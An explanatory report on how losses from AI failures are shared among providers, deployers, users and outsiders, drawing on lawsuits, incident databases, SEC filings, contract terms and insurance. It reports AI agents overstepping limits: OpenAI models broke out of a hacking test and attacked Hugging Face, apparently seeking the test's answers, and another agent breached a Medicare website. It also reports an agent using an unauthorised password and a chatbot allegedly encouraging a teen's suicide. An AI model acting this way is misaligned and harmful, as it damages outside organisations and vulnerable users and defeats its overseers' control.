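A business can also become a deployer by using AI in work it sells as its own. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte's report went online in July 2025 with references to research that did not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, alerted the media, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

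The provider of the model that probably contributed to the errors in Deloitte's report is unknown. Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* records that the revised report discloses the use of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to letters that the department released under freedom-of-information law, the department had agreed to the use of specific AI tools for analysing computer code, and it licensed and hosted those tools itself. Deloitte separately used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and it admitted that this use had probably contributed to the errors. The letters do not name the tools used for those two tasks, which could have run on GPT-4o or on something else.

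Deloitte's own conduct was also a cause. The firm could have looked up the references before delivering the report, and it acknowledged that it had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

The department was harmed first, because it had paid for independent advice and received a report that embarrassed it in public. The false references also credited real scholars with work they never wrote, including two nonexistent books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. On 8 September 2025 Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value, arguing that the payment had been for a report that met professional standards. Deloitte repaid it, the department confirmed to CFO Dive.

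Deloitte bore that cost and the cost of an internal review that its chief risk officer directed. It also corrected the report but maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Whether 22% was fair depends on how much a review with unreliable references is worth, which the two sides never had to settle in court. The released letters contain nothing about compensation for the misquoted scholars or a claim against an AI company.

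### Lawyers and invented citations

By far the largest group of documented cases comes from the courts. A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI is a deployer, and the model usually fails by inventing a court decision or a quotation. Asking for relevant cases is ordinary use, so the failure begins in the model. But the lawyer signs the brief, has a duty to check it, and can use a free online tool to see whether a cited case exists.

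Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin says it includes only fake citations that a court has dealt with. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers, though it is often misread as one.

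The opposing side is usually harmed first, because its lawyers spend paid hours looking for cases that do not exist. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a New York judge, Linda Kevins, complained in a January 2026 ruling that such errors waste the time and money of the other party and the court. Courts sometimes make the responsible lawyer cover that loss. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. A Canadian lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the profession's regulator. An expert in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure from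 any Canadian court or tribunal.

Most payments are much smaller. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Of these, 158 recorded a sum above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. The sums include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees, so they do not measure what the errors cost.

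The sanctions also partly reflect what lawyers did after someone caught the mistake, such as misleading the judge about fake citations. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said the lawyer would probably have received a lighter sanction by being more forthcoming.

Only 117 of the 587 entries name a tool, and about half of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model. In one case with a known model, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The toolmaker is ordinarily not a party to the lawsuit in which the false citation appears, so a judge punishing the lawyer has no occasion to make the toolmaker pay part of the penalty.

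Providers seem to have improved their models. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. The fourth quarter had only 117 cases by late November, although that figure will grow. Fake citations are the easiest errors to catch. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped a client's good arguments. If nobody notices such an error, the client may lose money or even the case, and no court will order anyone to pay for it.

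### Where the losses ended up

Some companies offered money or help to customers further down the chain. Replit promised its customer a refund, Railway restored its customer's data, and Anysphere and Deloitte refunded money to their customers. No model provider publicly compensated anyone in these cases, partly because the provider is often unidentified and partly because of the contracts between the firms.

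These cases were publicised, not randomly sampled, so they cannot show how often providers pay. A provider that quietly credits a large customer's account does not make the news, and neither does a small firm that loses a day's work and says nothing. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* has a longer list, of 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but it is not a random sample either, and Cyera, a security company, sells protection against that kind of damage.

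| Case | Model provider | First loss | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022–2024 | Unknown, if any | Traveller: C$650.88 | Air Canada: C$812.02, with interest and fees |
| Cursor support bot, 2025 | Not public | Users: false information about their subscriptions | Anysphere: refunds and lost subscriptions, amount unknown |
| Replit, 2025 | Unclear | Lemkin: live database and working time | Lemkin: working time, less any refund; Replit: promised refund and repairs |
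| PocketOS, 2026 | Anthropic | PocketOS and car-rental firms: three months of records | PocketOS and car-rental firms: disruption and extra work; Railway: recovery work |
| Deloitte Australia, 2025 | Unknown for the citations | Department: faulty report | Deloitte: A$97,587.11 and the cost of its review; department: staff time |
| Lawyers' invented citations | Usually unrecorded | Opponents and courts: wasted time; sometimes the client's case | Lawyers: median of $3,000 where a US entry records a sum; others: whatever nobody repays |

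## Incidents in which individuals and outside organisations bore the loss

Air Canada could repay Jake Moffatt, and Deloitte could refund part of its fee. A death or a false accusation is much harder to remedy, and an organisation that an AI agent breaks into may have no contract with anyone in the value chain.

The people and organisations that bear these losses fall into three groups. The first is people who use a chatbot. The second is people who do not use the system, but whom it describes or helps make a decision about, such as whether they get a job interview. The third is organisations with no link to the system.

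In several of the best-documented cases, one large company ran the whole system. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. Character.AI ran its own chatbot platform. These cases show how losses fall when the company with the most control over a system is also the only business running it. They provide no evidence on whether small deployers like the travel agency end up bearing the losses, because no small deployer was involved.

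### Users of a chatbot

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in Orange County, California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. He died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their central allegation is that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and helped with their son's plans over several months, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). They also allege that the chatbot presented itself as the only confidant who understood him and displaced his family and friends, as Duffy reported in *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (2025). They say it offered to write the first draft of a suicide note.

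In court, OpenAI alleged "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT by Adam, according to LexisNexis. In a public statement on 25 November 2025, the company said the complaint had quoted his chats selectively and that its court response included difficult facts about his mental health and life circumstances.

The word "misuse" matters because misuse would rule out a model-originated failure. But a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect a teenager to tell its chatbot about his despair, even if the terms of use forbid some of what he types. His behaviour differs from that of a traveller who coaxes a chatbot into a refund. If the parents' account is accurate, the failure looks model-originated. OpenAI disputes that account, and the full conversations are important evidence for deciding who is right.

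The Raines' case was the first of its kind against OpenAI, but another family had already sued Character.AI, a platform where users chat with AI characters. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in early 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in Florida that October, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had pulled him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. Newser's *Google to Settle Suit Alleging Chatbot Pushed Teen to Suicide* reports that the suit also named Google because of its ties to Character.AI, whose co-founders it had hired in 2024.

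The judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to the television station KEYT. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

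The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The families presumably received some money from the defendants, but outsiders can't tell how much, how the defendants split the payment or whether an insurer covered part of it. The exact amount of Moffatt's final loss, by contrast, is public.

The parents in both cases are also affected persons, although they took no part in the conversations. They had little chance to step in, because usually only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see a private chat.

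### People a system describes or decides about

In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint that had nothing to do with Mark Walters, an American radio host who talks about gun rights. ChatGPT falsely named Walters as the defendant and said the complaint accused him of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes this as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory output from a chatbot.

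Walters lost on 19 May 2025, when Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), one reason was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. Tedone (2026) lists two more: Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, even under the ordinary negligence standard, and had not shown any damages that he could recover.

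Only one person read the false summary, and that reader did not believe it, so Walters had little loss to recover. He presumably still had to pay his own legal costs for two years in court, since each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that a similar error cost it a lot of money. It sued Google in March 2025 because the AI-written summary above Google's search results contained a false claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive practices. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, customers cancelled contracts after the claim appeared, and the company is seeking more than $100 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court. Both errors involved an invented lawsuit, but Google showed its summary to people who were deciding whether to buy solar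 panels.

The activist Robby Starbuck has got further than Walters with a defamation suit. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let him proceed with claims over Google's Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Bard had allegedly produced false accusations of sexual assault against him.

People in this group have trouble finding out that anything went wrong. A chatbot's answer goes to the user who asked for it, and the person it describes usually learns of it only if that user passes it on. A job applicant may have even more trouble, because a rejection looks the same whether a model misread the CV or a manager preferred someone else. Walters and Wolf River at least each knew what the false statement was and which company's product had made it.

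### Organisations with no link to the system

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models carried out about 17,600 actions in an attack on Hugging Face's systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test's answers.

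Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI said that its security team had also noticed the unusual activity, but that Hugging Face had already stopped it and begun to investigate by the time the two teams made contact.

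According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), the agents reached five customer datasets, internal passwords and keys, a database and some source code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had reached users. OpenAI later added that the models had used publicly exposed login details to access four accounts on four other services. The models only read data in two of these accounts, but they used the third to relay traffic and the fourth to store data. On 28 July OpenAI was still notifying the owners of affected services.

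Hugging Face did most of the clean-up. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced passwords and keys, and brought in outside forensic specialists while its own staff worked around the clock. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which left them a small share of the work. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face had to run an openly available model on its own hardware. The company gave no figure for the total cost.

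OpenAI offered to help Hugging Face with the investigation and to give it access to a programme that lets defenders use its models' hacking abilities. It did not mention payment in its statement. Access to the programme may be valuable to Hugging Face in future, but it does not replace the staff time already spent.

The other break-in happened earlier and stayed hidden for much longer. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which was supposed to research medical spending, broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme, did not hear about it until September. Emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament allowed Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) to reconstruct the delay:

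| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours later |
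| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, when the incident had been in its own records for about a month. The government was then slow to pass on the news, and the prime minister's office heard of it roughly nine days after the email.

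OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The known losses are mostly public employees' time. Services Australia's security team worked on the case for days, including overnight, and the government ordered a review that produced 18 recommendations. OpenAI apologised and promised to set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). No payment to the government seems to have been made public.

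The Hugging Face break-in only partly fits the definition of a model-originated failure. Nobody told the models to attack an outside company, but OpenAI had asked them to exploit software flaws, had reduced their tendency to refuse such work, and had not contained them properly. The test environment was therefore a large part of the cause. The Medicare case fits better because the task was ordinary research, although that agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

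The two victims could only secure their own systems and watch for intruders, because choosing their AI suppliers more carefully would not have protected them. Hugging Face, a technology company with AI-based monitoring, detected the intrusion within days. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, yet it seems to have learned of the breach only from OpenAI's email. A business the size of the travel agency would probably have been even less likely to notice.

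Governments have responded partly by demanding faster notice of incidents. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report security incidents quickly. The Trump administration's AI task force warned developers on 9 October 2026 that they must disclose incidents immediately, as Eastland reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Early notice would help victims limit the damage and preserve evidence for a claim, though it would not determine who pays.

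### Who suffers harm in the incident databases

A handful of lawsuits and break-ins cannot show how common each kind of loss is. Public databases of AI incidents cover far more cases, but the count depends heavily on the collection method. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. People submit and review the entries in the first, while the second uses language models to sort news reports. Both miss the many harms that go unreported.

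Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful count of victims in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They read reports of 499 incidents involving generative AI and recorded up to two kinds of victim, up to two kinds of harm and every contributing failure for each. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Users and developers seldom suffered the most common kinds of harm. The main exception was damage to reputation.

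Most of the harm to bystanders came from how people used AI rather than from model failures. Malicious use, such as faking someone's voice or making sexual images of them without consent, contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, while false statements generated by a model contributed to only 56. When Li and colleagues looked only at harm to people who had interacted with the system, these false statements were the most frequent cause. On this evidence, model failures account for a much larger share of the harm to users than of the harm to bystanders.

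Misuse is also the largest category in the MIT AI Incident Tracker records used in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). Of 1,498 incidents, 567 are classified under malicious actors and 314 under system safety, failures and limitations.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, which Li and colleagues discuss, found the opposite, that the vast majority harmed the person directly using the system. That analysis covered all kinds of AI, and Li and colleagues think generative AI spreads harm differently. But the methods also differed, as the earlier team had language models classify the incidents while Li and colleagues did it by hand.

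All these proportions are rough. Deepfakes of famous people make the news, but employees may hide mistakes they made with a chatbot at work. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. Their study came out in May 2025, a year before agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare website, so it provides little information about organisations attacked by agents.

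*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 reported incidents involving children, but its percentages are shares of those reports and don't measure how likely a child is to come to harm when using a chatbot.

### What companies tell their investors

None of these counts includes money. One place to look for it is in company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets. Companies registered with the SEC must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If harm to outsiders eventually costs a company money, warnings about that harm should appear in its filings.

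*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies described in their filings. The researchers combined three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies involved in at least one incident. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident and recorded who had suffered harm, which companies had provided or deployed the system, and which of 24 types of risk it involved. It then looked for the same 24 types in the filings' passages about AI. A second model repeated part of the work, and the first model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

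In 2018 a researcher ran photographs of professional basketball players through Microsoft's emotion-recognition software, which attributed more negative emotions to black players than to white ones. The model that coded the incident classified it as discrimination. Microsoft had warned investors three months earlier that its datasets might contain "biased information", so the incident counted as disclosed in advance.

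Only 2,230 of the 9,001 incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had filings both before and after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Risk type disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed by the next regular filing? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
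| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. A stricter test would have found more such incidents, because even a vague sentence about flawed AI could count as a disclosure.

The 50% is an average over a decade. Companies missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure also varied widely by type of harm. Across the whole period, companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. They missed 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations and 78% of those that harmed society.

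Companies further downstream were less likely to have disclosed the risk beforehand. Companies had already described the type of risk in their filings for 58% of incidents in which they had provided the AI system, 38% in which they had both provided and deployed it, and 24% in which they had only deployed it. "Provided" refers to the finished system, so providers include integrators as well as model providers with their own products.

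This gap fits the idea that deployers know less about the risks of AI they did not build. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about faulty products, which can miss risks specific to AI. But the gap may also reflect which companies are in each group. Tesla had disclosed the risk in advance for 93% of its incidents, and it sells its driver-assistance software to private drivers, who do not count as deployers. Its crashes probably raise the figure for providers considerably, even though they have nothing to do with foundation models. Amazon had disclosed the risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents. The deployers in the sample are also companies large enough to register with the SEC, which excludes small businesses such as a five-person travel agency.

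Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. Almost everything the public knows about the rest comes from other sources, such as journalists, researchers and courts.

Model providers are particularly hard to identify when their model is part of another company's product. Allmendinger and colleagues normally linked an incident only to the companies that provided or deployed the finished system. Also counting the suppliers of components, including general-purpose models, added only 53 incidents. Alphabet accounted for 11 of these and Meta for 10.

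The 53 additions include only cases in which the supplier was both identifiable and registered with the SEC, so they do not show that models supplied to other companies rarely cause trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main suppliers, were private companies and therefore outside the sample, even though OpenAI appeared in more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The PocketOS deletion, for instance, could not have counted against Anthropic. Incident reports also often leave out whose model was involved, as with Cursor's support bot and Deloitte's false citations.

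The filings also don't show who paid. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they "observe disclosures but not costs". A company can warn every year that its chatbot might make mistakes and never compensate anyone. It can also pay a large private settlement over a risk it left out of its filings because the sum was small relative to its revenue. When a company did not disclose an incident, the researchers could not tell whether the incident had cost it anything.

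In the filings, companies disclosed 383 incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations. In the passages on 245 of them, the company named only itself as a potential victim, through lawsuits, fines, lost revenue or a damaged reputation.

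## How contracts and insurance move the loss

In the travel case, the agency got only $300 of its $1,600 back because its contract with the software firm capped claims at three months' fees. The software firm has its own contract with the model provider, and a firm that small almost certainly accepted the provider's published terms with a click.

### What the published terms provide

ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, dates OpenAI's current services agreement to 1 January 2026. The agreement has the same liability cap as OpenAI's May 2025 version. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are undated, but ConductAtlas has a version that took effect on 17 June 2025. Google Cloud changed its main terms on 1 June 2026.

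An integrator can also use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. Meta's Llama 4 licence, dated 5 April 2025, is a well-known example of a licence for such models, although newer open models often have other licences.

| | OpenAI (May 2025) | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Llama 4 licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise that outputs are accurate | None | None | None | None |
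| General liability cap | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | No figure, but no liability for lost profits or indirect losses |
| Claims the provider covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | None |
| Claims the customer covers | Its own application, its content, forbidden uses | Its inputs, forbidden uses | Its own materials, forbidden uses | Any claim arising from its use of the model |
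| Who must check outputs | Customer | Customer, which must also warn users | Customer | Customer |
| Changes to the model | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | No notice period in the main terms | 12 months' notice before Google ends a service | The downloaded copy stays the same |

OpenAI promises that its service will broadly match its documentation. That would help a customer if a documented feature were missing, but the documentation is unlikely to guarantee that a model will state a travel agency's refund terms correctly.

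All four make the customer responsible for checking the model's output. Anthropic's customers must also tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. In the travel case, the chatbot would have to tell travellers to check the cancellation terms elsewhere, and those who did would have little need for the chatbot. The warning also might not protect the agency, since Air Canada lost its case even though its chatbot had linked to the correct rule.

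For agents, the customer's duty extends to what the software does. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access and authority to give its agents, are responsible for what the agents do, and must supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences. This is easy to apply when someone gives an agent permission to delete bookings. It is harder to apply when an agent finds a password that nobody gave it, as PocketOS's did. (That agent ran on Claude, so OpenAI's terms did not govern it.)

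The right to change the model matters because an integrator can do everything right and still receive a worse model. When an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI notifies the customer, who has five business days to decide whether to leave. Smaller declines don't give the customer this right to leave. For example, a customer would struggle to argue that the move to GPT-5.5 was a material reduction, because the model's average scores rose even though it got worse at some questions.

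An integrator that downloads Llama avoids surprise updates, but it has to run the model itself. It gets no indemnity from Meta and must indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from its use of the model.

### Following a large loss down the chain

Suppose a faulty update makes the software firm's chatbot misstate cancellation terms for 50 travel agencies. Before anyone notices, 156 travellers lose $1,600 each, or about $250,000 in total. The agencies refund the travellers and claim against the software firm, which pays the model provider $6,000 a year.

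Each agency can recover at most $300 from the software firm, so the firm pays out $15,000. It can then recover at most $6,000 from the provider.

| Party | Pays out | Recovers | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agencies together | $250,000 | $15,000 | $235,000 |
| Software firm | $15,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| Model provider | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |

The downstream firms bear $244,000 of the loss, and the agencies bear most of that, at $4,700 each. If the software firm had promised to compensate the agencies fully, it would have borne the whole $244,000, about 40 times what it pays for the model each year.

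The provider might well pay less than $6,000, because the cap is only a maximum. The software firm would first need a valid claim, which is difficult when the provider has promised nothing about accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits. The firm would have to argue that the compensation it paid its own customers was a direct loss, and a tribunal might disagree. If the firm had been a customer for only three months when the failure happened, the cap would be $1,500, the amount it had paid by then.

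The caps cover more than breach of contract. Anthropic's cap extends to negligence and strict product liability, so a customer can't avoid it by suing in tort instead. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's main terms contain no such exception, although the governing law may impose one.

Both companies also send disputes to binding arbitration, in which an arbitrator decides instead of a court. Outside Europe, an Anthropic customer's case would go to a single arbitrator in San Francisco. With at most $6,000 at stake, preparing the case could easily cost more than the award. Arbitration is usually private, which may be one reason no payment from a model provider became public in the Replit, Cursor or PocketOS cases.

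Some integrators pass the provider's terms on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, that binds the buyer to the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. The buyer also acknowledges that outputs may be false. A travel agency that signed such an agreement would accept terms that Anthropic could later change.

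Recourse is weakest for the newest products. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. For products not yet fully released, Google Cloud limits its liability to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is lower, and provides no indemnity.

### Copyright claims and harmful answers

The providers do accept one kind of risk from their customers. If someone sues the software firm for copyright infringement over a model's output, the provider will generally defend the firm and pay what the court awards. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Microsoft, Adobe, IBM, Google, OpenAI and others offered such protection by the end of 2023, and Anthropic had just joined them. Google Cloud describes its protection as two indemnities, one for claims about its training data and one for claims about the model's output.

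OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply their caps to these indemnities, so the indemnities can be worth far more than the caps, but they have many exceptions. OpenAI will not cover output that the customer modified or combined with another company's products, or cases where the customer turned off a relevant safety feature. Anthropic likewise excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its service with other technology. An integrator's business is combining a model with other technology, so its coverage can depend on whether the combination caused the infringement.

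None of the three providers offers a similar indemnity for false or harmful answers. One likely reason is that the cost of a false answer depends on what the customer's product is for, while a copyright problem in the training data, which the provider chose, is much the same for every customer. A made-up fact may do no harm in a children's story but could cost a traveller $1,600.

Customers also indemnify developers. Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI against outside claims related to the customer's own application, and the cap does not limit this obligation. Suppose a traveller sued OpenAI over the chatbot's answer and won $1,600, and the defence cost $40,000. Under that wording, the software firm could owe $41,600, even though the model had made the mistake. The firm might be able to contest this, since some American courts won't make one party pay for another's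 negligence unless the contract explicitly requires it. Anthropic's clause is narrower and covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to forbidden uses. However, a traveller's question and the agency's terms are both inputs, so Anthropic could argue that its clause covers such a claim too.

### Why a contract cannot bind an outsider

A contract binds only those who agree to it. The traveller never accepted the model provider's terms, so the $6,000 cap cannot limit the traveller's negligence claim against the provider, if the law allows one. The same is true of a person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud, or a company whose systems an agent breaks into, unless they have accepted such terms.

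Unlike a bystander, a user such as the traveller may have accepted the agency's website terms. These might limit what the agency owes, although statutes restrict such limits.

Contracts can still decide which company reimburses another after an outsider wins a lawsuit. If a court orders the provider to pay an injured traveller $1 million, an indemnity may let the provider recover that sum from the software firm. But if the software firm has only $50,000, the provider still has to pay the traveller and can't recover the full amount. An indemnity from a small company therefore protects a provider much less than the contract's terms imply.

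### Why large customers get better terms

Customers who spend enough can negotiate the published terms. Anthropic's terms allow amendments that both sides sign. Large software buyers commonly ask for a higher liability cap, a separate and larger cap for data breaches, or a broader indemnity. A provider has good reason to consider these requests when the customer might take millions of dollars to a competitor.

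A customer paying $6,000 a year has much less to offer. If a lawyer on each side spent five hours on the contract at $400 an hour, the negotiation would cost $4,000, or two-thirds of a year's fees. Negotiating with every small customer would also leave the provider with thousands of slightly different contracts to track. Both sides may reasonably skip the negotiation, but the small customer then has to accept the terms the provider's lawyers wrote.

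Even without negotiation, a cap tied to fees lets large customers claim larger sums. On Anthropic's standard terms, a customer that had paid $10 million over the previous twelve months could claim up to that amount. Large customers can also suffer larger losses, but one wrong answer about a $2,000 holiday costs the same whatever the size of the firm behind the chatbot.

A small developer that uses Google's Gemini models through the Gemini API must accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and its general API terms. The November 2021 version of the general terms caps Google's liability at six months' fees, compared with twelve in Google Cloud's terms. For our software firm, this would halve the cap to $3,000.

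In March 2025, TermScout, a company that rates contracts, and CodeX, a Stanford centre for law and technology, reported that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims, and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. These figures cover AI vendors broadly, not just model providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer the intellectual property indemnity, so the 33% figure suggests that smaller vendors often don't. An agency that buys from an integrator may therefore have less protection than the integrator has from its model provider.

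Negotiated contracts are mostly confidential, so there is little public evidence of how much more large customers get.

### The dispute over caps

Providers have a reasonable case for limiting what they owe. They charge by the amount of text a model processes and usually don't know what a mistake would cost. Suppose a provider keeps $1,200 of the software firm's $6,000 after costs. If the firm's chatbot had a 1% chance each year of causing a $250,000 loss, full liability would cost the provider an average of $2,500 a year, about twice what it earns from the firm. The provider could raise everyone's prices, but then a maker of children's stories would pay for the risks of travel chatbots. It could also inspect every customer's product, but that would be slow and probably unwelcome.

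The integrator also controls many of the precautions. The software firm can make its program quote the booking terms word for word, and it decides whether the chatbot may cancel a booking without asking. If the provider paid for every mistake, it would pay for some that its customers could easily have caught.

Customers can reply that they cannot inspect the model's training or retrain it, and that a provider can see the same fault appear across thousands of products. Providers already distinguish between uses. For example, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited developers from using the service to give medical advice. A provider that can identify uses risky enough to forbid could presumably also offer better terms for uses it considers safe.

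The providers' argument is strong against unlimited liability but much weaker as a defence of a $6,000 cap. Fees depend on how much text a model processes, which has little to do with the harm a wrong answer can cause. Setting a minimum for the cap would help small customers without exposing the provider to unlimited claims. Google Cloud already does this for a different product, the services it runs on other companies' clouds, where it caps liability at twelve months' fees or $25,000, whichever is higher.

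With that minimum, our software firm could recover up to the full $15,000 it paid the agencies. The agencies would still bear the remaining $235,000 loss, because the software firm's own cap limits their claims.

### What ordinary insurance covers

A business that can't pass a loss to its supplier may be able to pass it to an insurer. Which policy applies depends mostly on the kind of harm.

General liability insurance, the basic policy for most businesses, covers claims for physical injury, property damage and a short list of other wrongs such as defamation. It might cover a claim by a traveller who ate a meal that the chatbot had wrongly described as free of nuts. It would not cover a claim by the traveller who lost $1,600, because that loss is purely financial, or by the owner of a deleted database, because the standard American form does not count electronic data as property.

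Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, fits the travel case better because it covers claims that a business's careless services cost someone money. But these policies often exclude refunds of the business's own fees, so such a policy might not have covered Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government. They also tend to exclude compensation that a business promises beyond what the law requires. If the software firm had agreed to compensate the agencies whether or not it was careless, its insurer could refuse to pay.

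Cyber insurance covers costs such as investigating a break-in, restoring data and replacing income lost while systems are down. Companies buy it for events like the attack on Hugging Face. The PocketOS incident would have been a harder case, because the agent used a valid token from the company's own files, and an insurer might have argued that nobody had broken in. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, so coverage would depend heavily on the policy's exact wording.

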